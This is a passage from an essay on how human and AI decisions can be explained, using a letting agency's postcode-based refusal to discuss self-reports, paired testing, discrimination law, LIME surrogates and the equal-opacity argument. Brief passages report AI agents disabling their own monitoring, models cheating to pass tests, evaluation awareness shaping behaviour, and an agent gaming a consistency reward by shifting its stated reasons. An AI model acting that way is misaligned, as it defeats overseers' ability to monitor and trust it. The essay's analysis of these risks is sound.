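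Anthropic has also tried to measure how often a model's belief that it is being tested affects what it does. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 in 32%. In cheema's view, Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. To find that out, researchers would need to know what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

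Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right, because when a language model writes the description, the description is another output and could include plausible details that the activity does not contain. Researchers can check a description by changing the activity and observing what the model does, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with a model's internal representation of desperation, but this takes much more work than reading the description.

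### What we can usefully ask a model

The best evidence that self-reports are accurate concerns general preferences. If the agency asked its agent how much income counts compared with references, a recent model could probably answer about as well as a person, and training might make it more accurate. The agency could also check the answer against a few hundred of the agent's decisions. We should be more careful with reports about attributes that a model has reason to deny using. Developers train models not to express discriminatory views, and this training might teach the agent to report a weight of zero for postcode even if postcode still influences its decisions. Neither Plunkett and colleagues nor *Worth the Weight* tested such preferences.

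A model can also give useful information about its confidence. The agent might report that the applicant was a borderline case. That would be a good reason for a person to look at her form again, even if the agent could not explain what decided the outcome.

Self-reports are least reliable about whether a particular factor influenced a particular decision. If the agent volunteers that it took the postcode into account, the agency should investigate, because models tend to leave out influences. If the agent doesn't mention the postcode, that is weaker evidence that the postcode had no influence. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the postcode influenced this refusal, and that the agent would acknowledge such an influence 70% of the time, about the average in Young's study, and would never report one that did not exist. If its plan does not mention the postcode, the chance that the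 postcode influenced the refusal falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%. If the agent acknowledged postcodes only as often as Young's models acknowledged the hint about an earlier conversation, the chance would still be about 39%.

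## How can an outsider explain an act without seeing how it was decided?

Neither the officer nor the program can be relied on to mention the postcode, so the applicant needs an explanation that does not depend on their reports. Doctors and detectives routinely use *inference to the best explanation* to explain things they did not see happen. An investigator lists the rival explanations of an act, works out what else to expect if each were true, and looks for evidence that fits one much better than the others. The investigator then accepts the explanation that best predicts the evidence, unless it was very unlikely to begin with.

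The refusal itself fits both income and postcode, so the investigator needs cases in which the two explanations predict different answers.

### Ten pairs of applications

Suppose an investigator sends the first branch ten pairs of made-up applications over several months. Both applications in a pair list the same income, job and references, but one gives an address on the applicant's street and the other an address in a better area. The names differ so the officer won't recognise the form, and the investigator tosses a coin to decide which name goes with which address. The officer gives both applications the same answer in six pairs, but accepts one and refuses the other in the remaining four.

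If only income counts, her answers should nearly always match, but she may have an off day, so we might expect them to differ in 5% of pairs. If the postcode counts, we might expect them to differ in 60%. The figure is not 100% because some incomes are so high or so low that the address makes no difference. To find how probable the results are on each explanation, we multiply the chances for the four pairs that differed and the six that matched:

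- only income counts: 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.0000046
- the postcode counts: 0.60⁴ × 0.40⁶ ≈ 0.00053

The second number is about 115 times the first, so the evidence favours the postcode by about 115 to 1.

The results multiply the odds that the postcode counts by 115, so the final odds are 115 to 1 only if the odds were even before the test. If we thought there was one chance in ten, the odds were 1 to 9, and the results raise them to 115 to 9, a probability of about 93%. If we thought there was one chance in a hundred, the results raise the probability only to about 54%.

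The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that an officer who goes only by income gives different answers to equivalent applications 5% of the time. She may be less consistent than that. If the rate were 15%, the evidence would favour the postcode by less than 3 to 1. If it were 30%, her inconsistency would explain the results almost twice as well as the postcode does. More generally, the method finds only the best of the explanations being compared, which may not include the true one.

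The investigator can test whether the officer is just inconsistent by sending pairs of applications that differ only in name and counting how often the answers differ. The investigator can also check which address was refused in each of the four split decisions. An inconsistent officer should refuse the better address about as often as the worse one, so the chance that all four would go against the worse address is 1 in 16. If they all did, the postcode explanation, which predicts that result, would be ahead again by about 9 to 1.

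We can learn more from the pairs about the officer's habits than about this refusal. Suppose she refused both applications in three of the six pairs that got the same decision. That would mean she refused seven applications from the applicant's street, four of which would presumably have succeeded from the better address. If the applicant is like those seven, there is about a 57% chance that the better address would have got her the flat. The investigator could improve this estimate by testing more applications with incomes close to the applicant's.

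### Reason, feeling or unnoticed influence?

Even perfect evidence that the postcode made the difference would show only that it was an explanatory reason. The postcode might have been her motivating reason, or it might have influenced her through her unease, or without her noticing. All three possibilities fit the four split pairs equally well, so an investigator who wants to tell them apart has to look for other differences.

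| How the postcode might have worked | What should reduce its effect |
|---|---|
| She took it as a sign of future arrears | Showing her that tenants from the street pay as reliably as anyone else |
| It made her uneasy | Making her wait until the next day to decide |
| It changed how she read the income, unnoticed | Having her grade the income before she sees the address |

None of these tests is decisive. Good news about the street's tenants might calm the officer's unease as well as correct her belief, and any mention of the street would draw her attention to an influence she had not noticed. The agency could prevent all three by hiding addresses from its officers. It can therefore treat the next applicant fairly without knowing which one occurred, though it would need to know that to decide how much to blame the officer.

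### How a court infers a motive

American courts regularly have to explain employers' decisions from outside, because few employers admit to discrimination. They mostly use a method from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a black civil rights activist, lost his job at the company and believed that its hiring and his dismissal were racist. He and other protesters used cars to block the roads to its factories. When he later applied for an advertised job there, the company rejected him, citing his illegal conduct. The court had two rival explanations for the rejection, the protest and his race.

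The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) describes the method in three steps:

1. The employee produces enough evidence to support an inference of discrimination. She can do this by showing that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for rejecting her.
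3. The employee has a chance to show that this reason was a *pretext*, a false reason covering for discrimination.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), courts also use these steps in housing cases. An American applicant in the letting case could therefore use them to argue that the officer objected to her street because of, say, the race of the people who live there.

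At the third step, the employee can either persuade the court that discrimination is the more likely motive or show that the employer's explanation is "unworthy of credence". *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* gives the example that Green could have proved pretext by showing that the company had kept or hired white people who took part in similar illegal acts. It adds that the company's earlier treatment of Green and its policy towards minority employees might also be relevant. The comparison with white protesters works like the paired applications because it keeps the illegal conduct the same and changes the race.

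A court can reject an employer's explanation for a decision without having found the real reason. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a shift commander at a halfway house alleged that his employer had demoted and then dismissed him because of his race. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee does not automatically win when a court rejects the employer's reasons. Proof that those reasons were a pretext supports an inference of discrimination, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, but the court still has to decide whether the employer discriminated.

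That seems logically right. If the letting officer's stated reason, the applicant's income, was false, she might have been hiding a prejudice, or she might have promised the flat to her cousin. Disproving one explanation makes every remaining one more probable, including ones nobody has mentioned. She might also have confabulated, giving a false reason that she believed, and the evidence against it would look much the same as evidence against a lie.

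*Ames* raised doubts about how courts use this method. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job at an Ohio state agency, which gave it to a lesbian candidate. The agency then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim at the first step. They required her, as a member of a majority group, to produce extra evidence that the agency was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". In terms of the paired applications, they gave her explanation lower starting odds than a gay employee's would have had.

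The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. It held that the statute protects individuals, so courts may not demand more evidence from some people than from others. The Court reached this conclusion without asking how often employers discriminate against majorities. A rule about evidence can therefore be unfair even if it is based on a correct estimate of what usually happens.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, went further and questioned the three steps themselves. He objected, among other things, that the third step doesn't fit decisions with more than one motive. It requires the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was not the true one, but the statute also forbids decisions in which race was "a motivating factor" alongside others. If an officer refused someone because of both income and race, income is a true but incomplete reason, so nobody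 can prove it false.

The Supreme Court had already ruled that courts should not use the three steps in cases of mixed motives. Thomas replied that nothing in the statute requires courts to sort cases this way. Sorting them is also difficult because a court has to know how many motives the employer had before it can choose its method, and the motives are what it is trying to discover.

Thomas also thinks the steps require too much too early. Courts now mostly use them to decide whether a case should go to trial. At that stage an employee normally has to show only that the facts are genuinely in dispute, but the third step is worded as a requirement to prove pretext.

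Two justices had these doubts, but courts still use the method. Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* reports that the Supreme Court declined to overrule it on 12 January 2026. The Court turned down another invitation to do so in the case of a dismissed careers counsellor, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. Some courts also let employees use the "convincing mosaic" standard, under which they can rely on all the circumstantial evidence taken together. The National Law Review describes a December 2025 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that a judge in Georgia had wrongly conflated this standard with the test for pretext. The mosaic standard is closer to inference to the best explanation. A manager's remark about a neighbourhood may make discrimination more probable without disproving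 what the manager said about income.

### Imitating a complicated program with a simple one

An investigator with access to the scoring program at the second branch can run thousands of pairs in an afternoon. But access does not guarantee an explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for why some of its AI agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

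One common approach is to build a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a complicated one closely enough for people to read the simple one instead. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a prominent example called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Applied to the letting program, it would work like this:

1. It starts from the form that the program refused.
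2. It makes many altered copies, changing the income on some, the postcode on others, and so on.
3. It runs the copies through the program and records their scores.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original form.
5. It fits a simple formula, which adds up the effects of a few features, to the scores.
6. It lists the features with the largest effects as the explanation.

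The result is easy to understand. In one of Peters's examples, a program has to decide whether a patient has flu or food poisoning, and LIME's explanation is "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The explanation is "local" because the formula is meant to fit only cases similar to this patient's.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a surrogate cannot be completely faithful to the original. If it were, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So the surrogate must be wrong about what the original does in some cases.

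Suppose, for example, that the letting program starts every applicant at 60 points. It takes off 20 for a low income, 10 for an address on the applicant's street, and a further 15 if both apply. An applicant needs at least 40 points. The surrogate can only add up separate effects, so it cannot represent the further 15. If it weights the four possible forms equally, its best-fitting formula starts at 63.75 points and takes off 27.5 for the income and 17.5 for the street.

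| Form | Program's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 15 | 18.75 |
| Higher income, same street | 50 | 46.25 |
| Same income, different street | 40 | 36.25 |
| Higher income, different street | 60 | 63.75 |

The surrogate is always off by less than four points, and it correctly identifies income as the larger influence. But it gives the wrong answer to the applicant's question. It predicts that she would still have failed if she had lived on a different street, when the program would have accepted her.

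Anyone who can run the program can catch this mistake by submitting her form again with a different postcode. It therefore makes sense to use a surrogate to choose which of several hundred features to check on the program itself. Rudin's objection is most serious for people who receive only the list of features and can't test it. She would rather developers used models that people can read, and she thinks such models need not always be less accurate.

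The statement "She would have scored 40 from a different street" is far simpler than the program and exactly true, so her argument does not show that every explanation of a complicated program is partly false. The statement is far from a full explanation, though, because it gives the effect of changing the postcode without describing how the program arrived at the score. LIME's formula does not describe that either, since the program never used it.

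### When the reasons can be exact

We can avoid the problem of fidelity if a program makes its judgements from principles that its designers have written down. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, describe such a program, HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). Its designers give it a description of a situation, including the possible acts, what each would cause and how good or bad the results would be. HERA then checks whether an act satisfies a principle written in logic. One is the "do-no-harm" principle:

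*An act is permissible if and only if, for every consequence, if the consequence is bad, the act does not cause it.*

HERA counts an act as causing a consequence if the consequence would not have happened without the act.

In Lindner and Möllney's example, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would divert it onto another track and kill someone else. The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever because the second person would otherwise live. It permits doing nothing because HERA treats inaction as causing nothing.

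To explain a verdict, HERA searches the same formula for two kinds of reason. A *sufficient reason* (a prime implicant, in logic) is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. A *necessary reason* (a prime implicate) is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different. The sufficient reason against pulling the lever is that the second person's death is bad and that pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, because the principle would allow the act if either were false.

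Sufficient and necessary reasons differ when a verdict has more than one ground. If pulling the lever would kill both people, each death is enough to forbid it, so neither death is necessary. The only necessary reason is then an either-or condition, such as that pulling the lever causes one death or the other. The counterfactual test failed in the same situation, when an officer would have refused because of either the income or the postcode. HERA handles it better because it can list each sufficient reason separately. Suppose a letting program refused anyone whose rent exceeded 40% of income or who owed money to a previous landlord. An applicant who failed on both counts could learn that each was enough for a refusal, and that a better-paid job alone would not get her the flat.

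These explanations are exact because the same formula produces both the verdict and the explanation. But they show only how the verdict follows from the principle and the description of the situation, and people supply both. Under a second principle, which permits any act that is not bad in itself, HERA's verdict is that the bystander may pull the lever. Lindner and Möllney point out that many textbooks reach the opposite verdict from such a principle, and that HERA would too if its designers had entered "pulling the lever" as bad in itself. A letting program could have the same weakness. If its rule was to refuse "unreliable" tenants, and a learned program had marked the applicant as unreliable because of her postcode, the exact explanation for the refusal would mention her unreliability but not her postcode.

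Some exact reasons are also the wrong kind to give. Lindner and Möllney take an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you does no harm" would be a strange and rather hurtful explanation, since a friend should come out of care. Finding reasons can also be slow. With more complicated principles, HERA took several minutes on an ordinary computer, because the number of combinations to search can grow exponentially.

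HERA's method cannot explain the officer's refusal or the learned program's score, because neither comes from a formula that anyone can read. Someone could write down a principle that gives the same answers and extract exact reasons from it, but those reasons would explain the original decisions only if the principle were a faithful surrogate.

### The moral orthosis

Wilks's *A moral companion* makes a more ambitious proposal, a program that would explain the acts of both people and machines in ethical terms. He takes the word "orthosis" from the computer scientist Kenneth Ford and colleagues. In medicine, an orthosis is a device, such as a brace, worn outside the body to support it, whereas a prosthesis replaces a missing part. A moral orthosis would likewise leave the agent's own decision process alone. It would work alongside the officer's brain or the scoring program, using its own stock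 of rules, causes and outcomes to suggest why the agent acted as it did.

Wilks's orthosis resembles an idea that Michie proposed, not entirely seriously, for old programs that nobody understood any longer but that were too large and expensive to replace. He suggested wrapping each one in an AI program that would stop it from doing anything disastrous. The wrapper would not need to understand the old program, and its own workings would be open to view. The orthosis, however, would explain actions rather than intervene to prevent them.

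To explain a person's acts, the orthosis would need to know a great deal about that person. Wilks would get this knowledge from a *Companion*, a kind of conversational program he had already worked on. A Companion stays with its owner for years and learns through dialogue about the owner's habits, preferences, choices and history. It might have recorded confessions that are crucial to explaining what the owner did. It would simulate emotion, so that its owner could talk to it about feelings, and would reason about what people believe and want from their different points of view. Its explanations could therefore cite feelings as well as reasons. Wilks imagines people consulting their own Companions, as a kind of therapy, to understand why they had acted as they did.

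The officer's Companion would have a lot of information that an investigator would struggle to get. She would probably have complained to it about the tenant who left owing rent and the manager who blamed her, and she might have admitted that she disliked the street. But most of this information would come from her, and she could not mention an influence she had never noticed. A record of her decisions would help fill that gap, though perhaps not completely. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, observers who saw all of a person's choices described that person's preferences less accurately than the person did. A Companion would have both the choices and the conversations, so it might do better than it could with either alone, but Wilks offers no test of this.

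An orthosis for the scoring program would start with less background history than a Companion has, but with much better evidence. It could rerun the program on altered forms as often as needed, which no Companion can do with its owner. Its explanations would be as faithful as its experiments allowed, and Rudin's objection would apply to whatever it had not checked.

Wilks recognises that the orthosis would start with only *possible* explanations and would have to find the best one. Knowing the officer well makes this harder in one respect, because a program with ten years of her conversations could find a convincing background for almost any decision, as her colleague could for both a refusal and an acceptance. We might therefore test the orthosis with a version of the choice blindness experiment, telling it that she had accepted an applicant she refused. If it explained the acceptance as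 fluently and confidently as it explains real decisions, its confidence would not help us judge whether its explanations were correct.

A fairer test would have the orthosis predict the officer's decisions on the next hundred applications and record the predictions before she decides, with one set based on its own explanation and another on the main rival. If its explanation passes, it deserves some trust as an account of how she generally decides. It could still be wrong about the refusal that the applicant wants explained, for the same reason the ten pairs could be.

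Peters argues that when people give a reason for what they did, they often then make themselves act in line with it, which makes them more predictable to others. An officer who says she goes by income may start to do so. An explanation from outside lacks this advantage, because if an orthosis attributes the same reason to her, she isn't committed to it unless she accepts it.

Wilks calls the courts society's orthosis for deviant behaviour because they look for the best explanation of what someone did. This comparison leaves out much of what makes a court's explanation worth believing. In court, each side has a motive to find weaknesses in the other's explanation, someone else decides between them, and a party who fails to prove a case loses even if nobody offers a better explanation. A single orthosis that both proposes an explanation and judges it to be the best has no opponent looking for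 its weaknesses.

Someone would therefore have to check it, but neither the agency nor the officer is well placed to do so. If the agency controlled the officer's Companion, she would have good reason to confess nothing to it. If she controlled it, the applicant would have little reason to trust an explanation that excused her. Making the orthosis readable, as Michie's wrapper was supposed to be, would help people find errors in its reasoning and see why it chose an explanation, but not whether that explanation was true. The applicant's representatives would also need the officer's past decisions so they could test a rival explanation on the same evidence.

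## Is a plausible explanation enough for those affected?

Suppose the second branch adds a tool to its scoring program that puts a short, sensible reason in every refusal letter. The applicant's letter gives "income" as the reason. The tool predicts the program's decisions fairly well, but nobody has checked what lowered her score. When she complains that the reason is a guess, the agency replies that she can't verify the officer's reasons either, and that nobody asks to inspect the officer's thinking.

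### The equal-opacity argument

The agency's reply is a rough version of what Peters calls the *equal opacity argument*. He finds it in the work of several philosophers, including Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, and Buckner (2021). It has four premises:

1. People explain their decisions after the fact, and their explanations often miss what produced the decision.
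2. We accept these explanations as good enough, even from judges and officials.
3. Machines can provide explanations of the same kind that are no less accurate.
4. We should hold people and machines to the same standard unless there is a relevant difference between them.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should accept plausible after-the-fact explanations from machines as well as from people. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions and object only to the demand that it reveal a program's inner workings.

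They support the first premise partly with examples from the courts. Common-law judges have to give reasons, but a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for precedents to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. The experiments on self-knowledge support a narrower premise, because people can often say how much the features in front of them affected their decision but miss influences they would not have thought relevant.

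To support the third premise, Zerilli and colleagues point to two explanations a driver might receive from a car insurer. One lists how strongly age, experience and night driving affected the price. The other tells the driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night. Both resemble the reasons people give each other. When Mary stays at home on a Saturday to save money for a house, people accept that reason without wanting an account of her neurons.

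Buckner thinks people judge machines unfairly because of *anthropofabulation*, which means measuring animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought. In this picture, people reason calmly and have direct access to their own motives.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because accepting an explanation does not show that it is good enough. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people tried to push into a queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. We also don't always accept the reasons people give. Courts, for example, let employees prove that an employer's stated reason was a pretext. If people and machines should meet the same standard, we could raise the standard for people instead of lowering it for machines.

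The third premise depends on what "accurate" means. In later work that Peters quotes, Zerilli proposed that a machine's explanations should predict its decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict people's decisions. Suppose 100 people apply, and the letting program ignores income and refuses everyone from poor postcodes.

| | Low income | Good income |
|---|---|---|
| Poor postcode | 45 people, all refused | 5 people, all refused |
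| Better postcode | 5 people, all accepted | 45 people, all accepted |

An explanation that cites income predicts the result correctly for 90 of the 100 applicants, but it is false for every one of them. The 45 people with low incomes in poor postcodes would wrongly conclude that a better-paid job would get them a flat. Peters gives a similar example, in which a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity but its explanations cite age. Explanations can therefore pass Zerilli's test and still mislead the people who receive them.

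### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

The fourth premise allows different standards if there is a relevant difference. Peters argues that there is one, because people tend to live up to the reasons they state. If a recruiter rejects someone for lack of experience and then ignores inexperience in the next candidate, colleagues will complain that she is inconsistent. The wish to avoid such criticism can lead her to follow her stated reason in later decisions, even if it was confabulated at first.

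Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. Participants who had defended a face they originally rejected tended to pick that face when they later chose between the same two again. In Strandberg and colleagues' study of political opinions, people who had unknowingly defended a view opposite to their own still leaned towards that view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

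Unlike a program with an explanation tool attached, an officer may start to follow the reason they gave, but this mostly helps future applicants. If the officer wrongly tells an applicant that she was refused a flat because of her income, and decides by income from then on, the next applicant from her street may get one. The first applicant still missed out on a flat because of her postcode, and the explanation she received is still false.

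Self-regulation also depends on somebody noticing when a person departs from her stated reasons. Peters infers that people usually keep to theirs, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But the officer's applicants never see each other's forms, so they could not accuse her even if she were inconsistent. Peters expects self-regulation to work best in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check each other's decisions. Self-regulation would not correct an influence that the officer cannot detect, such as the postcode's effect on how she reads a payslip.

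He also argues that some hidden human processes have respectable origins. A doctor's snap judgement may come from reasons she learned in training and has since forgotten, whereas a program may have found its correlations without anyone considering whether they were good reasons. He concedes that people absorb prejudices the same way they absorb professional norms, so the argument applies better to a well-trained doctor than to an officer who has picked up her colleagues' opinions about certain streets.

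### Could a machine commit itself to its reasons?

Peters wrote in 2022 that AI explanation systems "currently" cannot change the systems they explain. A tool like LIME reads the scoring program's outputs, but its explanations don't affect the next score. Peters thinks this is because people use complicated programs for their accuracy, and if a simple explanation dictated the decisions, the complicated program would be unnecessary.

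This describes the second branch well, but not the language-model agent at the third, whose written plan can affect what it decides. The agency could tie the agent's decisions more closely to its stated reasons by saving the reason it gives each applicant, showing the agent these reasons before later decisions, and rewarding it in training for decisions that fit them. The agent would then have the kind of feedback that Peters found missing. It would still be needed, because a commitment to refuse anyone whose rent exceeds half their income settles some applications but leaves the agent to judge the rest.

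But an agent could earn this reward by changing its reasons instead of its decisions. If it always cited "overall affordability", almost any decision would fit that reason. It could also obey the income rule exactly and decide by postcode whenever the rule left the decision open. People do both too, so the agency should check the agent with paired applications, as it would check the officer.

Peters's argument therefore applies to designs in which one system decides and a separate one explains, not to machines in general. Even an agent with this training differs from the officer, who keeps to her stated reasons partly because she cares what others think of her. The agent's consistency depends on its developers, who might accidentally remove it when they next retrain the model. The applicant would therefore need the agency to promise to keep checking its consistency.

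### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose reply Peters summarises, argues that the institutions around human decisions, such as legal norms and scrutiny by other people, may compensate for the limits of one person's mind. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that these checks work so well. Appeals are often restricted, and a review they cite found that publicity before a trial affects judges and jurors in similar ways. They add that it is unfair to compare one machine with a whole committee.

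Maclure's point is convincing for a judge whose reasons other lawyers will read, but much less so for the letting officer if nobody reviews her refusals. An agency could put a program under the same scrutiny, and a reviewer would learn more from the program than from a person because she could run it again. The important difference here is whether anyone checks the decision.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but objects that the hidden processes of machines are more dangerous. Human thinking evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so we know roughly what can go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill mentions the fear that a machine might destroy humanity by carrying out its instructions in a strange way, and the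 more ordinary fear that machines will develop new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them.

The second fear matters to the applicant. An investigator who suspects the officer of prejudice knows to test for postcode, race and accent, but the program might penalise a combination of job title, bank and moving date that nobody would think to test. Familiar prejudices also do harm, and they can be worse when they are widely shared, because an applicant has nowhere else to go if every officer in town dislikes the same street. Hill's argument is a reason to test machines more widely, but a plausible explanation in a letter would not reveal an unfamiliar form of discrimination.

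Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that machines, unlike people, do not respond to blame or punishment. They reply that people need such incentives only because bad motives can make them behave badly, whereas nobody can give a machine an incentive to do so. That assumption is no longer safe, because developers now train models with rewards, and models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheat to pass a test.

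They allow one exception. A stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because otherwise there would be little reason to use them. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard and specify the kinds of situation that call for it.

A simpler reason for a stricter standard is that we can expect people to find out what they easily can. So we can reasonably ask the second branch to rerun the applicant's form with another postcode, even if we would accept a less certain answer from the officer. For the same reason, we would sometimes expect more when a person made the decision. If the first branch has ten years of files showing whom the officer refused, it should check them before repeating her explanation.

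### Asking for a justification instead

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think that people affected by a decision are mainly owed a justification, not an explanation. In their view, tools like LIME are presented as giving a motivating reason but give, at most, a normative one. They propose no longer claiming to give motivating reasons. An agency can give normative reasons for a decision without knowing how the program reached it.

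They also argue that we can trust something without understanding it. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain. Understanding can also reduce trust, as in their example of a simple, completely transparent program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it slightly reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car.

Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with a judge who hears an appeal. She asks whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound, not what really moved the trial judge, who may have been a prosecutor and may still favour the police. Similarly, a hospital that places a patient low in the queue for a kidney should be able to defend that decision by citing his medical need, his chance of surviving surgery and the claims of other patients. They think people should write such justifications, because choosing between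 competing values requires moral judgement. Having to write one gives the decision maker a reason to stop and think, shows respect for the patient and creates a record that others can challenge.

This proposal suits general policies. If the agency refuses everyone whose rent exceeds 40% of income, the applicant can argue that the limit is too low, and neither side needs to know what anyone was thinking. It works less well for a single refusal. On any appeal, the agency could justify the refusal by citing the applicant's rent, which is 52% of her income, even if the officer refused her because of the street she lives on.

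Babic and colleagues admit that decision makers can invent false justifications, and that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe, though they treat bribery as an extreme exception. But a hidden motive is exactly what someone who suspects discrimination is complaining about. Their account of Tom's case raises the same difficulty. They suggest we may hold that his race should never influence the hospital's decision, whatever the consequences, but we can't know whether the hospital has respected that principle without finding out what did influence the decision.

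They could reply that a good justification should also cover the pattern of decisions. They imagine a queue in which 50 older, sicker white patients all come before 50 younger, healthier black patients, and they doubt that anyone could justify it. Suppose the letting agency's files show 40 applicants with similar references and rent at about 52% of income. The agency refused 16 of the 20 who lived on the applicant's street and 6 of the 20 who lived elsewhere. Each of the 16 refusals looks justifiable alone, but the agency also has to justify treating the two groups differently, and it can't do so by citing income, because rent was about the same share of income in both groups.

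Comparing cases in this way answers much of the objection. The applicant still can't be sure about her own case, because the agency would probably have refused about 6 of the 20 even if it had treated her street like the others. The comparison also brings back some of the explanation that Babic and colleagues hoped to do without, since the files matter as evidence that the street made a difference. To justify an individual refusal, the agency therefore has to explain at least enough to rule out the grounds on which it must not act.

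### Who has to answer?

An applicant who receives a refusal letter can't ask it whether her mother's guarantee would help. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that responsibility includes *answerability*, which means being able to give reasons to the people one's decisions affect. Since Aristotle, philosophers have mostly asked whether responsible agents controlled what they did and knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh adds the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility "patient". The agent is responsible to the patient as well as for the act, and the patient may demand reasons or have others demand them on her behalf.

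Coeckelbergh assumes that only human beings can be responsible and really give reasons, so he wants machines to be transparent enough for people to answer for them. In his view, the person explaining a decision need not include every cause but should select what the other person wants and needs to know, and developers should ask those affected what explanations they would find useful. Where machines decide too fast for anyone to answer for them, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

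This tells the applicant whom to ask, but an employee who knows only what the explanation tool produced can do little more than repeat the letter. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) explain what that employee would need. They imagine Herbert, a human resources manager who receives recommendations from a hiring program. Because the program is biased against black female applicants, it advises him to reject April, a black woman. An official body has accredited the program, so Herbert reasonably trusts it and rejects her.

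Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Like Davidson's man at the light switch, he knows his act under only one of its descriptions. Baum and colleagues hold that people are directly responsible for an act under a description only if they are in a position to know that the description fits, so Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination. If he could see that the program had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was a historically black one and doubt the recommendation.

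He also needs the program's reasons when he disagrees with its choices. Suppose he ranks April among the top three candidates because of her grades and experience abroad, but the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have left her out because people with her qualifications do soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, he has no good way to decide whether to trust it or himself. If he follows it only when its choices match his own, the company gains nothing by using it.

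Herbert needs motivating reasons, which here loosely means the information that actually led to the recommendation. Baum and colleagues disagree with Babic and colleagues on this point, and Baum and colleagues seem right about anyone who has to approve a decision. A list of good grounds for rejecting April would help Herbert defend the rejection but not find out whether it was a mistake. A false but plausible explanation could do more harm than none. With no explanation, Herbert would at least know that he didn't know why the program rejected April, but he might stop looking if the tool gave "lack of experience" as the reason.

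Baum and colleagues want somebody to be open to blame, not just able to answer questions. The prospect of blame should make Herbert more careful. They also think that April, unlike a victim of a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology from someone, because people built and used the system that harmed her. They accept gaps in responsibility where the stakes are low or there is no time for a person to intervene.

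Their argument implies that an agency cannot make an employee responsible for a decision just by having her sign it. Suppose an employee at the second branch approves 200 of the program's refusals a day and sees only a score and the word "income" for each. A refused applicant could blame her, but she could not have known what she was approving. The managers who gave her the job would be more suitable to blame, since they could have given her the program's reasons and the time to check them.

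### What European law demands

Some of these demands already have legal force in the European Union. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Coeckelbergh wrote in 2019 that the regulation gave people a right to information but not to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer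 how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

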